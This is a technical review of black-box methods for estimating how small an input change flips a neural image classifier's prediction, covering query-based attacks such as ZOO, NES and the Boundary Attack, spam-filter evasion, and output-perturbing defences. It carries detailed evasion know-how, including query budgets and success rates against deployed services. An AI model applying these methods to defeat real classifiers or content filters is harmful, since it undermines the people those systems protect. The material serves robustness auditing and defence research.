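# Black-box estimation of minimum-norm adversarial perturbations against neural network classifiers

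## The smallest change that flips a prediction, and what an outsider can observe

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a different answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the stock example of a network that labels a photograph "panda" and then mislabels a second photograph that looks identical to the human eye. Many changes to a given input will alter the answer, and most of them are large. The minimum-norm perturbation is the smallest one, and its length is a common measure of how robust the classifier is at that input.

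Someone who has the network's weights can use gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that flips a prediction. An outsider, such as a customer or an auditor of a commercial image-recognition service, can only send inputs and read outputs. The outsider has to estimate the perturbation's length and direction from a limited number of outputs, and the quality of the estimate depends on how much information each output contains.

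### The formal problem

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, d is 784: one brightness value between 0 and 1 per pixel. The network computes one score for each of K classes, the logits z₁, …, z_K, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The top label is the class with the highest probability. Since all the probabilities share a denominator, z_a − z_b = log p_a − log p_b for any two classes a and b. The margin is this difference between the predicted class and a rival. It is positive at x and zero where the two classes tie. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score.

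Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the search for the smallest perturbation δ as follows, with y for the correct label:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to argmax_k z_k(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The second condition keeps the result a valid image, with no pixel darker than black. If the classifier classifies x correctly, the first condition requires the prediction to change. If it already misclassifies x, the distance is zero.

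The symbol ‖δ‖ₚ stands for the ℓp norm of the vector δ, which measures its size. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 0.7. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value, 0.4.

The choice of norm changes both which perturbation is smallest and its measured size. Suppose a two-class model is linear, its margin at x is 1, and the margin rises by 3 for each unit of the first feature and by 4 for each unit of the second. The smallest ℓ1 change that brings the margin to 0 lowers only the second feature, by 0.25. The smallest ℓ∞ change lowers both features by 1/7. The smallest ℓ2 change has length 0.2 in the direction (−3, −4). A distance is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm is stated. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model robust to changes spread over the whole input may be much weaker against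 changes to a few pixels.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues state that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation ends exactly on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. This holds where the boundary is smooth and the limits on pixel values do not interfere. The perturbation therefore points along the boundary normal at the boundary point nearest the input, which is not known in advance.

In the untargeted version above, any wrong class will do, while a targeted version requires a particular one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the targeted problem for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, minimising the ℓ2 norm subject to a chosen label and valid pixels. They called the exact computation hard in general, so they approximated it. The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances over all the wrong classes.

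### Minimum distance and fixed budget

Many attacks fix a budget ε in advance and search for any perturbation of size at most ε that changes the label, rather than the smallest one. For each input, the attack either succeeds or fails. Robust accuracy summarizes the results on a test set as the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack at that budget.

Accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs whose minimum distance exceeds ε, so the minimum distances give the accuracy at every budget. If five test inputs have distances 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1, where the first is misclassified from the start, accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 0.25, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 1. An evaluation at a fixed budget of 0.5 would give only the 40%. The accuracy curves of different models can cross, so their ranking can depend on the budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs,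 Scionis and colleagues found that moving ε away from the reference value of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, shifted 17 defences by five or more places under ℓ2.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction among black-box attacks. Attacks that use only labels minimise the distance to the original input, while attacks that use probabilities reduce the margin inside a ball of fixed radius ε. If an attack that uses probabilities succeeds, the minimum adversarial distance is at most ε. To get a tighter bound, the attacker has to shrink the perturbation afterwards or repeat the attack with smaller radii.

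### What each level of access gives

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the system's architecture and parameters. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries return. Among black-box attacks, NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, which use confidence scores or logits, from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label.

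Someone with the weights can compute the margin's slope in all d input directions with one backward pass, while an outsider who sees only probabilities gets the margin's value at a single point per query. If a service returns 0.90 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog", the margin is log 9, about 2.20. If a slightly darker copy of the image gets 0.89 and 0.11, the margin has fallen to about 2.09, so the outsider learns that darkening the image moves it closer to being classified as "dog". Score-based methods estimate the gradient from such differences.

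With labels alone, both queries return "cat". The outsider learns only that the margin is positive at both points. Queries deep inside a class therefore provide little information, and the useful ones fall on both sides of the boundary. For this reason, the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) starts from an image that the model already assigns to another class, such as random pixels, and moves toward the original while staying misclassified. Given a point on each side of the boundary, an outsider can locate a crossing by repeatedly halving the gap between them. Ten label queries narrow a gap of 10 units to about 0.01. But this gives the distance along only one line, and the nearest boundary point probably lies in another direction.

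Attacks with less access can help an evaluator because they don't depend on gradients. A defence can mask its gradients, for example by adding steps that have no useful derivative, and gradient-based attacks then fail even though the decision boundary is no further away. Brendel and colleagues argued that label-only attacks are less affected by this masking, and that the label is often the only output available from deployed systems.

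An attacker can also use few or no queries by training a substitute model, computing a perturbation on it with full gradients, and trying the result on the target. A perturbation that transfers gives an upper bound on the target's distance, though only a query to the target can confirm that it works. For attacks that rely on queries, NIST reports that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000. That figure is for finding any successful perturbation, and finding one close to the minimum can take far more queries.

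### Estimates, upper bounds and lower bounds

Papers on robustness report three kinds of number under similar names, and they support quite different claims.

An estimate of the distance to the decision boundary combines measurements with an assumption about the classifier's shape. Suppose the margin at x is 1 and falls at a rate of 2 per unit of distance in some direction. If it keeps falling at that rate, the boundary is 0.5 away. If the true margin at distance t is 1 − 2t − 3t², it has the same value and slope at x but reaches zero at t = 1/3. If it is 1 − 2t + 0.75t², the value and slope at x are still the same, but it reaches zero at t = 2/3. The estimate of 0.5 is too large in the first case and too small in the second, and measuring the value and slope at x cannot distinguish the two cases.

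A perturbation that changes the label gives an upper bound on the true minimum without any such assumption, and one query is enough to confirm the change. The bound may be loose. DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the approximation's boundary, produced perturbations with a median ℓ2 length of 0.15 in one CIFAR-10 comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, while their own variant found 0.10. They also scaled DeepFool's perturbations down and found that many still changed the label at around nine tenths of their length, so the original points lay past the boundary. An outsider can run this test with labels alone. If even slight shrinking restores the original label, the point is on the boundary, but a shorter perturbation may still exist in another direction.

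A guaranteed lower bound is a radius within which no perturbation changes the prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls this a certified radius and stresses that its proof must not depend on whether any particular attack succeeds. A failed attack doesn't establish such a bound, because the attack may have been weak, badly started or hindered by hidden gradients. If an auditor has a working perturbation of length 0.8 and a certified radius of 0.3, the true minimum distance lies between the two. An estimate of 0.5 is plausible but doesn't narrow the guaranteed range.

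### From spam filters to deep networks

The query version of the problem predates the interest in deep networks. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) considers a spammer who can send test messages through a filter and see which ones it blocks. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and wants to find the accepted message that differs least from an ideal sales pitch. The paper measures this difference with a weighted ℓ1 distance, which multiplies the absolute change in each feature by that feature's weight and adds up the results.

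For a linear filter with continuous features, their algorithm comes within any chosen factor 1 + ε of the lowest cost, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. It starts from the blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match the accepted one until the label flips, which shows that the last feature changed has nonzero weight. A binary search along that feature finds a point almost on the boundary. Starting near that point, the algorithm measures how far it must move each other feature to flip the label; the shorter the move, the larger the weight. It then uses the relative weights to pick the feature with the most weight per unit of cost and changes only that one, as in the ℓ1 case of the linear example above.

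Features that are either present or absent, like words, turned out to be harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known. But when all changes count equally, a simpler search finds a solution with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tested it on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They knew the filters' weights, so they could compute the true minimum for comparison. More than half the successful runs came within 17% of the minimum, and the worst used 50% more changes. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. These figures exclude the runs in which the search never found a first useful feature, which were 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

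*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers that split the input space into two regions, one of them convex (it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points). If the region with x's original label is convex, queries can prove a lower bound on the size of the smallest successful perturbation. When several points around x keep that label, every point between them does too, so no perturbation within the largest ball around x that fits between them can succeed.

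This works efficiently for ℓ1 but not for ℓ2. When the original label's region is the convex one, any algorithm that guarantees an ℓ2 result within a factor of 1 + ε needs at least α^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case, where D is the number of dimensions and α = (1+ε)²/((1+ε)²−1). With 784 dimensions and a tolerance of a factor of two, that is more than 10⁴⁸ queries. A neural network's regions need not be convex, so an outsider who knows nothing else about the network cannot get a general ℓ2 guarantee from labels. Certificates require other methods, such as analysing the weights or randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input and certifies the voting classifier instead of the original.

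In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to construct adversarial examples for neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues reduced one MNIST network's accuracy to zero with changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square). In the same experiments, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than fifteen times as large, left 51% of the digits correctly classified. Random noise is less effective because it is spread over hundreds of directions, so very little of it points toward the decision boundary.

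In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial perturbations mainly to their linear behavior. In a linear model with many input pixels, tiny changes to every pixel add up to a large change in the margin when the sign of each change is chosen according to that pixel's weight. If a network is nearly linear around an input, a few local measurements can also provide information about a decision boundary some distance away, and most black-box estimates rely on this. By 2017, the Boundary Attack could search for adversarial examples against large image networks using only predicted labels, and it found perturbations about as small as those from gradient-based attacks.

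### KL divergence and covariance

An outsider who sees probabilities can compare whole output distributions as well as single margins. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a distribution q is from a reference distribution p:

KL(p, q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The KL divergence KL(p, q) averages the log-ratio of the probabilities that p and q assign to each class, weighted by p, and is zero only when the distributions are equal. If a two-class model returns p = (0.9, 0.1) for an image and q = (0.8, 0.2) for a perturbed copy, then KL(p, q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. Swapping p and q gives about 0.044, so unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions.

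The divergence also does not show which way the prediction moved. If the perturbed copy had returned (0.99, 0.01), the divergence would have been 0.144, about four times as large, even though the model had become more confident in its original answer. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases a robustness score on the divergence that small input changes cause, which it approximates with the Fisher matrix. Such a score measures how sensitive the output is, and converting it to a distance to the boundary takes a further step.

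The variance of a random quantity is its average squared deviation from its mean. The covariance of two random quantities is the average product of their deviations, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A covariance matrix lists the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere.

Two such matrices matter for black-box estimates. One is the label covariance, the covariance matrix of a label drawn at random from the model's output probabilities. If these are (0.9, 0.1), the label is (1, 0) for the first class or (0, 1) for the second. Each entry has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the covariance between them is −0.09, because one entry is 1 exactly when the other is 0. For any probability vector p, the matrix is diag(p) − ppᵀ. With two classes, the variance peaks at 0.25 when the classes are equally likely and drops to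 about 0.001 when one class has probability 0.999.

An outsider often probes a model by adding random vectors to the input, and chooses the query covariance, which is the covariance of those vectors. If the noise on two neighbouring pixels is independent, with standard deviation 0.1, the noise on each has variance 0.01 and the covariance is zero. If both pixels always receive the same noise, the covariance is also 0.01, and the outsider never tests what happens when one pixel brightens while the other darkens.

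## Estimating the distance from output probabilities

When a service returns probabilities, an outsider can find the margin at the input with one query and use further queries nearby to measure how fast the margin falls. Dividing the margin by its steepest rate of fall gives an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. Measuring the slope takes nearly all the queries, because an image has thousands of input directions and a pair of queries measures the slope along only one of them.

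### The first-order distance

Write m_k(x) = z_y(x) − z_k(x) for the margin between the predicted class y and a rival class k, and g_k for the gradient of that margin, the list of its slopes along the d input directions. For a small perturbation δ,

m_k(x + δ) ≈ m_k(x) + g_k · δ

The rival draws level when the right-hand side reaches zero, so the perturbation has to lower the margin by m_k(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can do: |g_k · δ| ≤ ‖g_k‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. Some perturbation always reaches this limit, so the smallest one that closes the gap has size m_k(x)/‖g_k‖_q. In the untargeted problem any rival will do, which gives the first-order distance:

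distance ≈ min over k ≠ y of m_k(x) / ‖g_k‖_q

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so for an ℓ2 distance the outsider divides the margin by the ℓ2 norm of the gradient. For an ℓ∞ distance the divisor is the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and for an ℓ1 distance it is the gradient's largest entry in absolute value. For the linear model from the previous section, with a margin of 1 and slopes of 3 and 4, this gives ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 distances of 1/5, 1/7 and 1/4, as before.

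In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derived the formula for linear classifiers, where it is exact. Their attack applies it to networks step by step, a greedy procedure that they note is not guaranteed to find the true minimum. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), for instance, still uses the ℓ2 version to measure how close an input lies to a boundary when studying how lower-precision weights move that boundary.

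The estimate takes the minimum over rival classes because the second most likely class need not be the nearest. Suppose a model returns 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.02 for "fox". The log-probability margins between "cat" and its rivals are 2.42 for "dog" and 3.81 for "fox". If the gradients of these margins have ℓ2 lengths of 2 and 5, dividing each margin by its gradient's length gives estimated distances of 1.21 to "dog" and 0.76 to "fox".

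*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) replaces the separate gradients with a single number, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes of all the logits. The first-order distance is at least the smallest margin divided by the product of √2 and this number. This bound applies only to the first-order approximation, so the true distance can be smaller than the bound.

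The approximation's error depends on the terms it leaves out. *Neural Expansion* (2026) keeps these terms as a remainder. Along a fixed direction, the exact distance to the crossing is the sum of the margin at x and the remainder at the crossing, divided by the rate at which the margin falls at x. In the two curved examples from the previous section, where the estimate was 0.5, the remainders are −1/3 and +1/3, and the formula gives the true distances of 1/3 and 2/3.

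### Why the logarithm matters

The numerator takes one query, because the margin is a difference of log-probabilities. Bhagoji, He and colleagues base their attacks on this fact in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*. A single response gives the exact margin for every rival class, and the queries used to measure one margin's gradient also measure the others. An unknown fixed rescaling of the logits does not change the ratio. For example, if a service divides every logit by 2 before applying softmax, the margin and its gradient both halve.

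Plain probabilities give a much worse estimate. In a two-class model whose margin is 8 and falls by 10 per unit of distance, the boundary is 0.8 away. The probabilities are 0.99966 and 0.00034. Their difference is 0.9993, and it falls by only 0.0067 per unit of distance because softmax flattens out when one class dominates. Dividing the difference by this rate gives an estimated distance of 149. *ZOO* (2017), which describes the first attack covered below, calls the logarithm essential because well-trained networks often put nearly all the probability on one class.

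### One pixel at a time

With the margin in hand, the outsider still needs its gradient. The direct method nudges one input value up and down by a small step h and compares the results:

slope along pixel i ≈ [m(x + h e_i) − m(x − h e_i)] / 2h

Here e_i is 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. Estimating all d slopes takes 2d queries, which is 1,568 for an MNIST digit, 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph (d = 3,072), and 536,406 for a 299 × 299 image, the input size of Inception-v3, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet.

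*ZOO* feeds these slopes into the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method that looks for a minimum-norm perturbation. The attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(m(x′), 0)

where m(x′) is the smallest margin over the rivals at the perturbed image x′. The second term disappears once the label has changed, and from then on the search only shortens the perturbation. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and on small images the attack tries up to nine values of it by binary search. Since a full gradient is so expensive, *ZOO* updates a batch of 128 pixels at a time, which takes 256 queries for the slopes.

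On small images, the resulting perturbations are nearly as short as those of the white-box attack. In untargeted tests on MNIST, the average ℓ2 length was 1.496, against 1.481 with true gradients. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.200 against 0.180, about 11% longer. The gap was much wider on Inception-v3, at 1.20 against 0.37, and the attack had an 89% success rate. For the Inception-v3 tests, the attack fixed c, stopped after 1,500 batches, and searched only perturbations enlarged from a 32 × 32 grid. In a harder, targeted test, the attack took 15,227 batches to change a "bagel" into a "grand piano", and only then could it start shortening the perturbation. The run ended after 20,000 batches with a perturbation of length 3.4. At 256 queries a batch, that is about 5 million queries for one image.

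All these lengths, including the white-box ones, are upper bounds on the true minimum. Comparing them therefore shows how much longer the perturbations are without access to gradients, but not how far either attack is from that minimum.

### Random directions and grouped pixels

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, gave up on measuring pixels separately. Their method, called NES after the natural evolution strategies it borrows from, adds Gaussian noise to the whole image, queries the image with the noise added and with the same noise subtracted, and uses the difference to weight the noise vector. *Output Randomization* (2021), which proposes a defence against such attacks, writes the estimate as

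ĝ = (1 / 2Nσ) Σ_i [L(x + σu_i) − L(x − σu_i)] u_i

where L is the function whose gradient the attacker wants, each u_i is a vector of independent standard normal values, and σ plays the part of the step h. A noise vector that raises L counts positively and one that lowers it counts negatively, so the sum leans toward the gradient.

With σ = 0.001 and 50 queries per gradient estimate, the attack changed Inception-v3's prediction to a randomly chosen class for 99.2% of 1,000 images. It used a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 gradient estimates. Computing a single gradient pixel by pixel would take roughly 50 times as many queries. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) also obtains the Fisher matrix from queries of this kind.

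But NES accepts any successful perturbation that changes no pixel by more than 0.05, rather than looking for the smallest one. Over 268,203 input values, a change of 0.05 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of 25.9, while the white-box attack in *ZOO* needed 0.37 on average to change the same network's label. Targeted changes need more than that, but the limit is still large enough for a perturbation to succeed when its direction is mostly wrong. A success therefore gives only a loose upper bound of 0.05 on the ℓ∞ distance to the target class.

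Bhagoji and colleagues also worked within a fixed ℓ∞ budget, and tested two ways of cutting the 2d queries. The first, random grouping, divides the pixels into random sets, moves all pixels in a set together, and assigns each the average slope. Sets of eight reduce the number of queries for a CIFAR-10 image from 6,144 to 768. The second measures slopes along principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation in a collection of images. It needs 800 queries for 400 components, and access to data that resembles the training set.

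A single step along the sign of the full gradient changed the label of 86.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 66.8% with grouped pixels. Re-estimating the gradient over ten steps raised these rates to 100% and 99.0%, with 61,440 and 7,680 queries respectively, so repetition made up for most of the accuracy lost to grouping. Against Clarifai's commercial filter for unsafe images, grouping succeeded on 95.2% of 21 images with around 200 queries each.

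| Method | Queries per gradient estimate | What the search does |
|---|---|---|
| *ZOO* | 2d for all pixels, 256 for a batch of 128 | Minimises ℓ2 length together with the margin |
| NES (Ilyas and colleagues) | 50 | Raises the target class within an ℓ∞ budget |
| Full differences (Bhagoji and colleagues) | 2d | Lowers the margin within an ℓ∞ budget |
| Groups of eight pixels (Bhagoji and colleagues) | 2d/8 | Lowers the margin within an ℓ∞ budget |
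| 400 principal components (Bhagoji and colleagues) | 800 | Lowers the margin within an ℓ∞ budget |

### Length is cheaper than direction

The first-order ℓ2 distance uses only the gradient's length. Constructing the perturbation also requires its direction, and the two have very different prices.

Draw N Gaussian vectors u_i and measure the slope s_i = u_i · g along each. Since the entries of u_i are independent standard normal values, s_i is itself normal, with mean zero and variance ‖g‖₂². The average of the squared slopes therefore estimates the squared length:

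‖g‖₂² ≈ (1/N) Σ_i s_i²

The square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance v has a standard deviation of √2 · v, so the average of N such squares has a relative error of about √(2/N), regardless of the dimension d. With N = 200, the relative error is 10% for the squared length and about 5% for the length, whether the image has 3,072 input values or 268,203.

Suppose the outsider estimates the gradient's direction by measuring the slope along N random unit vectors at right angles to each other. These vectors span an N-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, and by symmetry this subspace contains on average a fraction N/d of the gradient's squared length. For d = 3,072 and N = 200, that fraction is 6.5%. The best estimate of the gradient from these measurements then has a cosine of about √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.26 with the true gradient, which is an angle of about 75 degrees.

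Suppose the margin is 2.2 and the 200 squared slopes average 19.4. The estimated gradient length is √19.4 = 4.4, so the first-order distance is 0.5, give or take 0.025. This estimate takes 401 queries. If the auditor then moves along the estimated gradient direction until the label changes, the resulting perturbation is 1/0.26 times the minimum length, or about 2, even in a perfectly linear model. Finding a perturbation within 10% of the minimum would take about 2,540 directions, or 5,080 queries. An auditor can thus get a good first-order estimate of the distance with far fewer queries than it takes to find a perturbation close to that length.

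The average N/d assumes no prior knowledge of the gradient, and attacks such as Bandits do better by using earlier gradients and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. The low-query estimate also applies only to ℓ2. Estimating an ℓ∞ distance requires the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is between 1 and √d times its ℓ2 norm (√d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image), depending on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels.

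The length of ĝ, the vector that NES returns, is a poor estimate of the gradient's length, because ĝ contains a large random part in addition to the gradient. Its expected squared length is (N + d + 1)/N times the true value. In the example above the factor is 16.4, so ĝ is about four times too long, and using its length would give a distance of an eighth of a unit instead of a half. For Inception-v3 with 25 pairs of queries, ĝ is about 100 times too long. Ilyas and colleagues give a bound according to which the estimated gradient has nearly the right length for a number of samples that doesn't depend on the dimension. The bound holds for the list of N slopes, suitably scaled, but not for the summed vector. Their attack is unaffected because it uses only the sign of each entry.

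Grouping pixels causes the opposite error. When slopes within a group have mixed signs, they largely cancel. Groups of eight then retain about an eighth of the gradient's squared length, so an uncorrected distance would be too large by a factor of about √8, or 2.8.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, used gradient length to detect images that someone had altered to look as if they had been in a model's training set. They found that such images have unusually small gradients. With true gradients, their detector had an AUC of 0.91 on CIFAR-10, meaning that it ranked an altered image and a genuine training image correctly 91% of the time. With gradients estimated from confidence scores and 100 random directions, the AUC was about 0.82. They scaled each direction to length one and took the length of the summed vector,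 which makes the estimate more than 500 times smaller than the true gradient length. This constant factor doesn't affect the ranking, but anyone using the estimate in the distance formula would have to correct for it.

### Choosing the step

Every slope so far comes from a difference over a finite step, and the size of the step has to balance two errors. If the reported margins carry independent errors with standard deviation τ, the two-sided difference along a direction u is approximately

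m′ + h² m‴ / 6 + noise of standard deviation τ / (√2 h)

where m′ and m‴ are the first and third derivatives of the margin along u. The middle term comes from curvature and shrinks with the step. The last comes from imprecise outputs and grows as the step shrinks. A one-sided difference, which compares m(x + hu) with m(x), saves almost half the queries but has a curvature error of h m″/2, which falls only in proportion to h.

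If m‴ = 6 and τ = 10⁻⁶, about what six or seven correct digits would give, the error is about 0.01 at a step of 0.1, almost all from curvature, and about 0.007 at a step of 0.0001, almost all from noise. The total error is smallest, about 0.00015, at a step near 0.007. In general, the best step grows with the cube root of τ, so it is ten times as long when the outputs are a thousand times noisier.

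*ZOO* used h = 0.0001 throughout. The attack normally rewrites each pixel with a function that flattens out near black and white. Most pixels in MNIST digits are black or white, so the estimated slopes vanished at the limits of numerical precision. Bhagoji and colleagues used a step of 0.01 when they differenced the log-probabilities, but needed 1.0 for the cross-entropy loss, which they found less sensitive to changes in the input. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so a step of 1.0 covers the whole range.

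With Gaussian directions, the queries move further from the image than the step size suggests. A vector of d standard normal values has a length of about √d, so the step of 0.001 that Ilyas and colleagues used on Inception-v3 moves the image by 0.52. That is further than the average perturbation of 0.37 that changed the network's label in the white-box tests. The label usually stays the same because very little of the movement is toward the boundary, but the estimated slopes describe the network's average behaviour over a region about as wide as the distance being estimated. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that the Gaussian estimate is unbiased for the gradient of this smoothed function. It is unbiased for the gradient at x itself only when the margin has no relevant curvature over that region.

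### Rounded and saturated probabilities

Services often report probabilities to only a few decimals. In a two-class model at 0.90 and 0.10, the margin has to move by about 0.055 in either direction to change the second decimal. If a pixel has a slope of 1 and the step is 0.01, the margins at the two queries differ by only 0.02, so both usually return 0.90. The outsider then estimates the slope as zero, and a gradient made up mostly of zeros gives a distance that is far too large.

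Bhagoji and colleagues tested rounding the output probabilities as a defence. Rounding to two decimals reduced the success rate of all their attacks to 28.0% or less, including the repeated attacks that had succeeded almost every time. Yet Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, found rounding to be a weak defence. The results probably differ partly because Bhagoji and colleagues kept the attack's settings, including the step size, unchanged. An attacker who knows about the rounding can take steps long enough to change the last digit, although longer steps increase the error from curvature.

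Longer steps cannot recover the margin when the rival class's probability is rounded to 0.00. The outsider then knows only that this probability is below 0.005, so in a two-class model the margin exceeds about 5.3 and could be 6 or 60. The outsider cannot put an upper limit on the first-order distance until they find a point closer to the boundary where the returned probability is above 0.00.

Very confident networks cause this even when the service returns many decimals. Aithal and Li measured how much the probability of a class other than the top one changes between the two queries of a pair. The median change was 10⁻²¹ on their MNIST network and 4 × 10⁻⁹ on Inception-v3, where they used a smaller step. A service that returns full floating-point numbers can represent such small probabilities, and their logarithms still give a usable slope, but a service that prints eight decimals returns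 them all as zero.

### Noisy outputs

Aithal and Li study a service that adds a little random noise to each probability it returns. An error of σ in a probability p becomes an error of about σ/p in its logarithm, and the finite difference then divides that error by the step. If a rival class has probability 0.001 and the noise has standard deviation 0.0001, each log-probability is off by about 0.1. With h = 0.001, the slope is off by 71. Averaging repeated queries can reduce this error to 1, but it takes 5,000 repetitions at each of the two points for every direction.

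They calculate that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would multiply the number of queries an attack needs on their CIFAR-10 network by about 5,000, with almost no loss of accuracy. The calculation uses a simplified model of gradient descent with assumed constants. It also assumes that the noise is small compared with the probability, but the lesser classes on that network had an average probability of 0.001, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The noise interferes less with the attack when the rival class is a strong runner-up, and the untargeted distance often depends on such a rival.

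Javeri and colleagues measured this more directly by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the logits of a CIFAR-10 network and capping every attack at 1,000 queries. The success rate of the ℓ2 version of Bandits, which estimates gradients, fell from 82.7% to 12.5%. The ℓ∞ version of Square Attack, which changes whole patches of pixels and keeps any change that lowers the margin, fell only from 99.4% to 64.1%, because its changes are large enough that their effect is often detectable despite the noise.

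Noise also makes the model look less robust than it is. Random errors raise the average of the squared slopes by τ²/(2h²), because squared errors can't cancel. In the example with a margin of 2.2 and a true average of 19.4, τ = 0.01 and h = 0.001 give an excess of 50, which raises the estimated length from 4.4 to 8.3 and lowers the estimated distance from 0.50 to 0.26. Measuring each slope twice and averaging the products of the two readings, instead of the squares, removes this bias if the errors are independent. Increasing h to 0.01 would also cut the excess to 0.5, but each query on a CIFAR-10 image would then lie about 0.55 from x, farther away than the boundary.

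Random logit scaling is a defence that randomises the outputs in a more structured way. It multiplies all the logits by a single random number, which Javeri and colleagues drew between 0.5 and 10 in their tests. This makes the margin and its slopes unreliable, but with three or more classes the random number cancels from the ratio of two margins in the same response. That ratio is zero exactly where its numerator is zero, so an outsider could apply the first-order formula to the ratio instead. This fails when the scaling pushes the smaller probabilities to zero, which Javeri and colleagues suspect happens for some inputs.

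### Outputs built to mislead

In October 2026, Javeri and colleagues published the gradient confusion defence, which introduces errors that, unlike random ones, do not average out given enough queries. It leaves the network unchanged but alters its output probabilities, always in the same way for the same input.

An attacker wants to reduce the gap between the top two probabilities, so for each query the defence computes the gradient of this gap. It then searches for a different probability vector that would suggest a gradient pointing as far from the true one as possible. The top label must stay the same, and the absolute changes to the probabilities may add up to at most 0.5. The defence cannot solve this problem exactly, because the gradient that the attacker sees depends on the altered outputs themselves. It therefore assumes that the altered logits respond to the input much as the original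 ones do. For ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 classes. If the altered vector still has the wrong class on top, a final step corrects it.

The tests used 1,000 images per data set and at most 1,000 queries per image:

| Network and attack | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Bandits ℓ2 | 82.7% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Bandits ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 28.1% |
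| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Square Attack ℓ2 | 87.8% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Square Attack ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, Bandits ℓ∞ | 87.1% | 35.7% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, Square Attack ℓ∞ | 97.9% | 33.8% |

Accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same, and answering a query took about 15% longer. The defence beat its rivals in most but not all comparisons. Random logit scaling held Bandits ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 to 25.1%, and an earlier defence that reverses the local slope of the attacker's loss held Square Attack ℓ∞ on ViT-B/16 to 26.7%.

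The defence degrades the probabilities that legitimate users receive. On ImageNet the changes added up to 0.58 on average, more than the stated limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales and repairs the vector after the constrained search. A change of 0.58 could turn 0.90 and 0.10 into 0.61 and 0.39. The margin would drop from 2.20 to 0.45, making the numerator of the distance formula about five times too small, before counting any error in the outsider's slope measurements.

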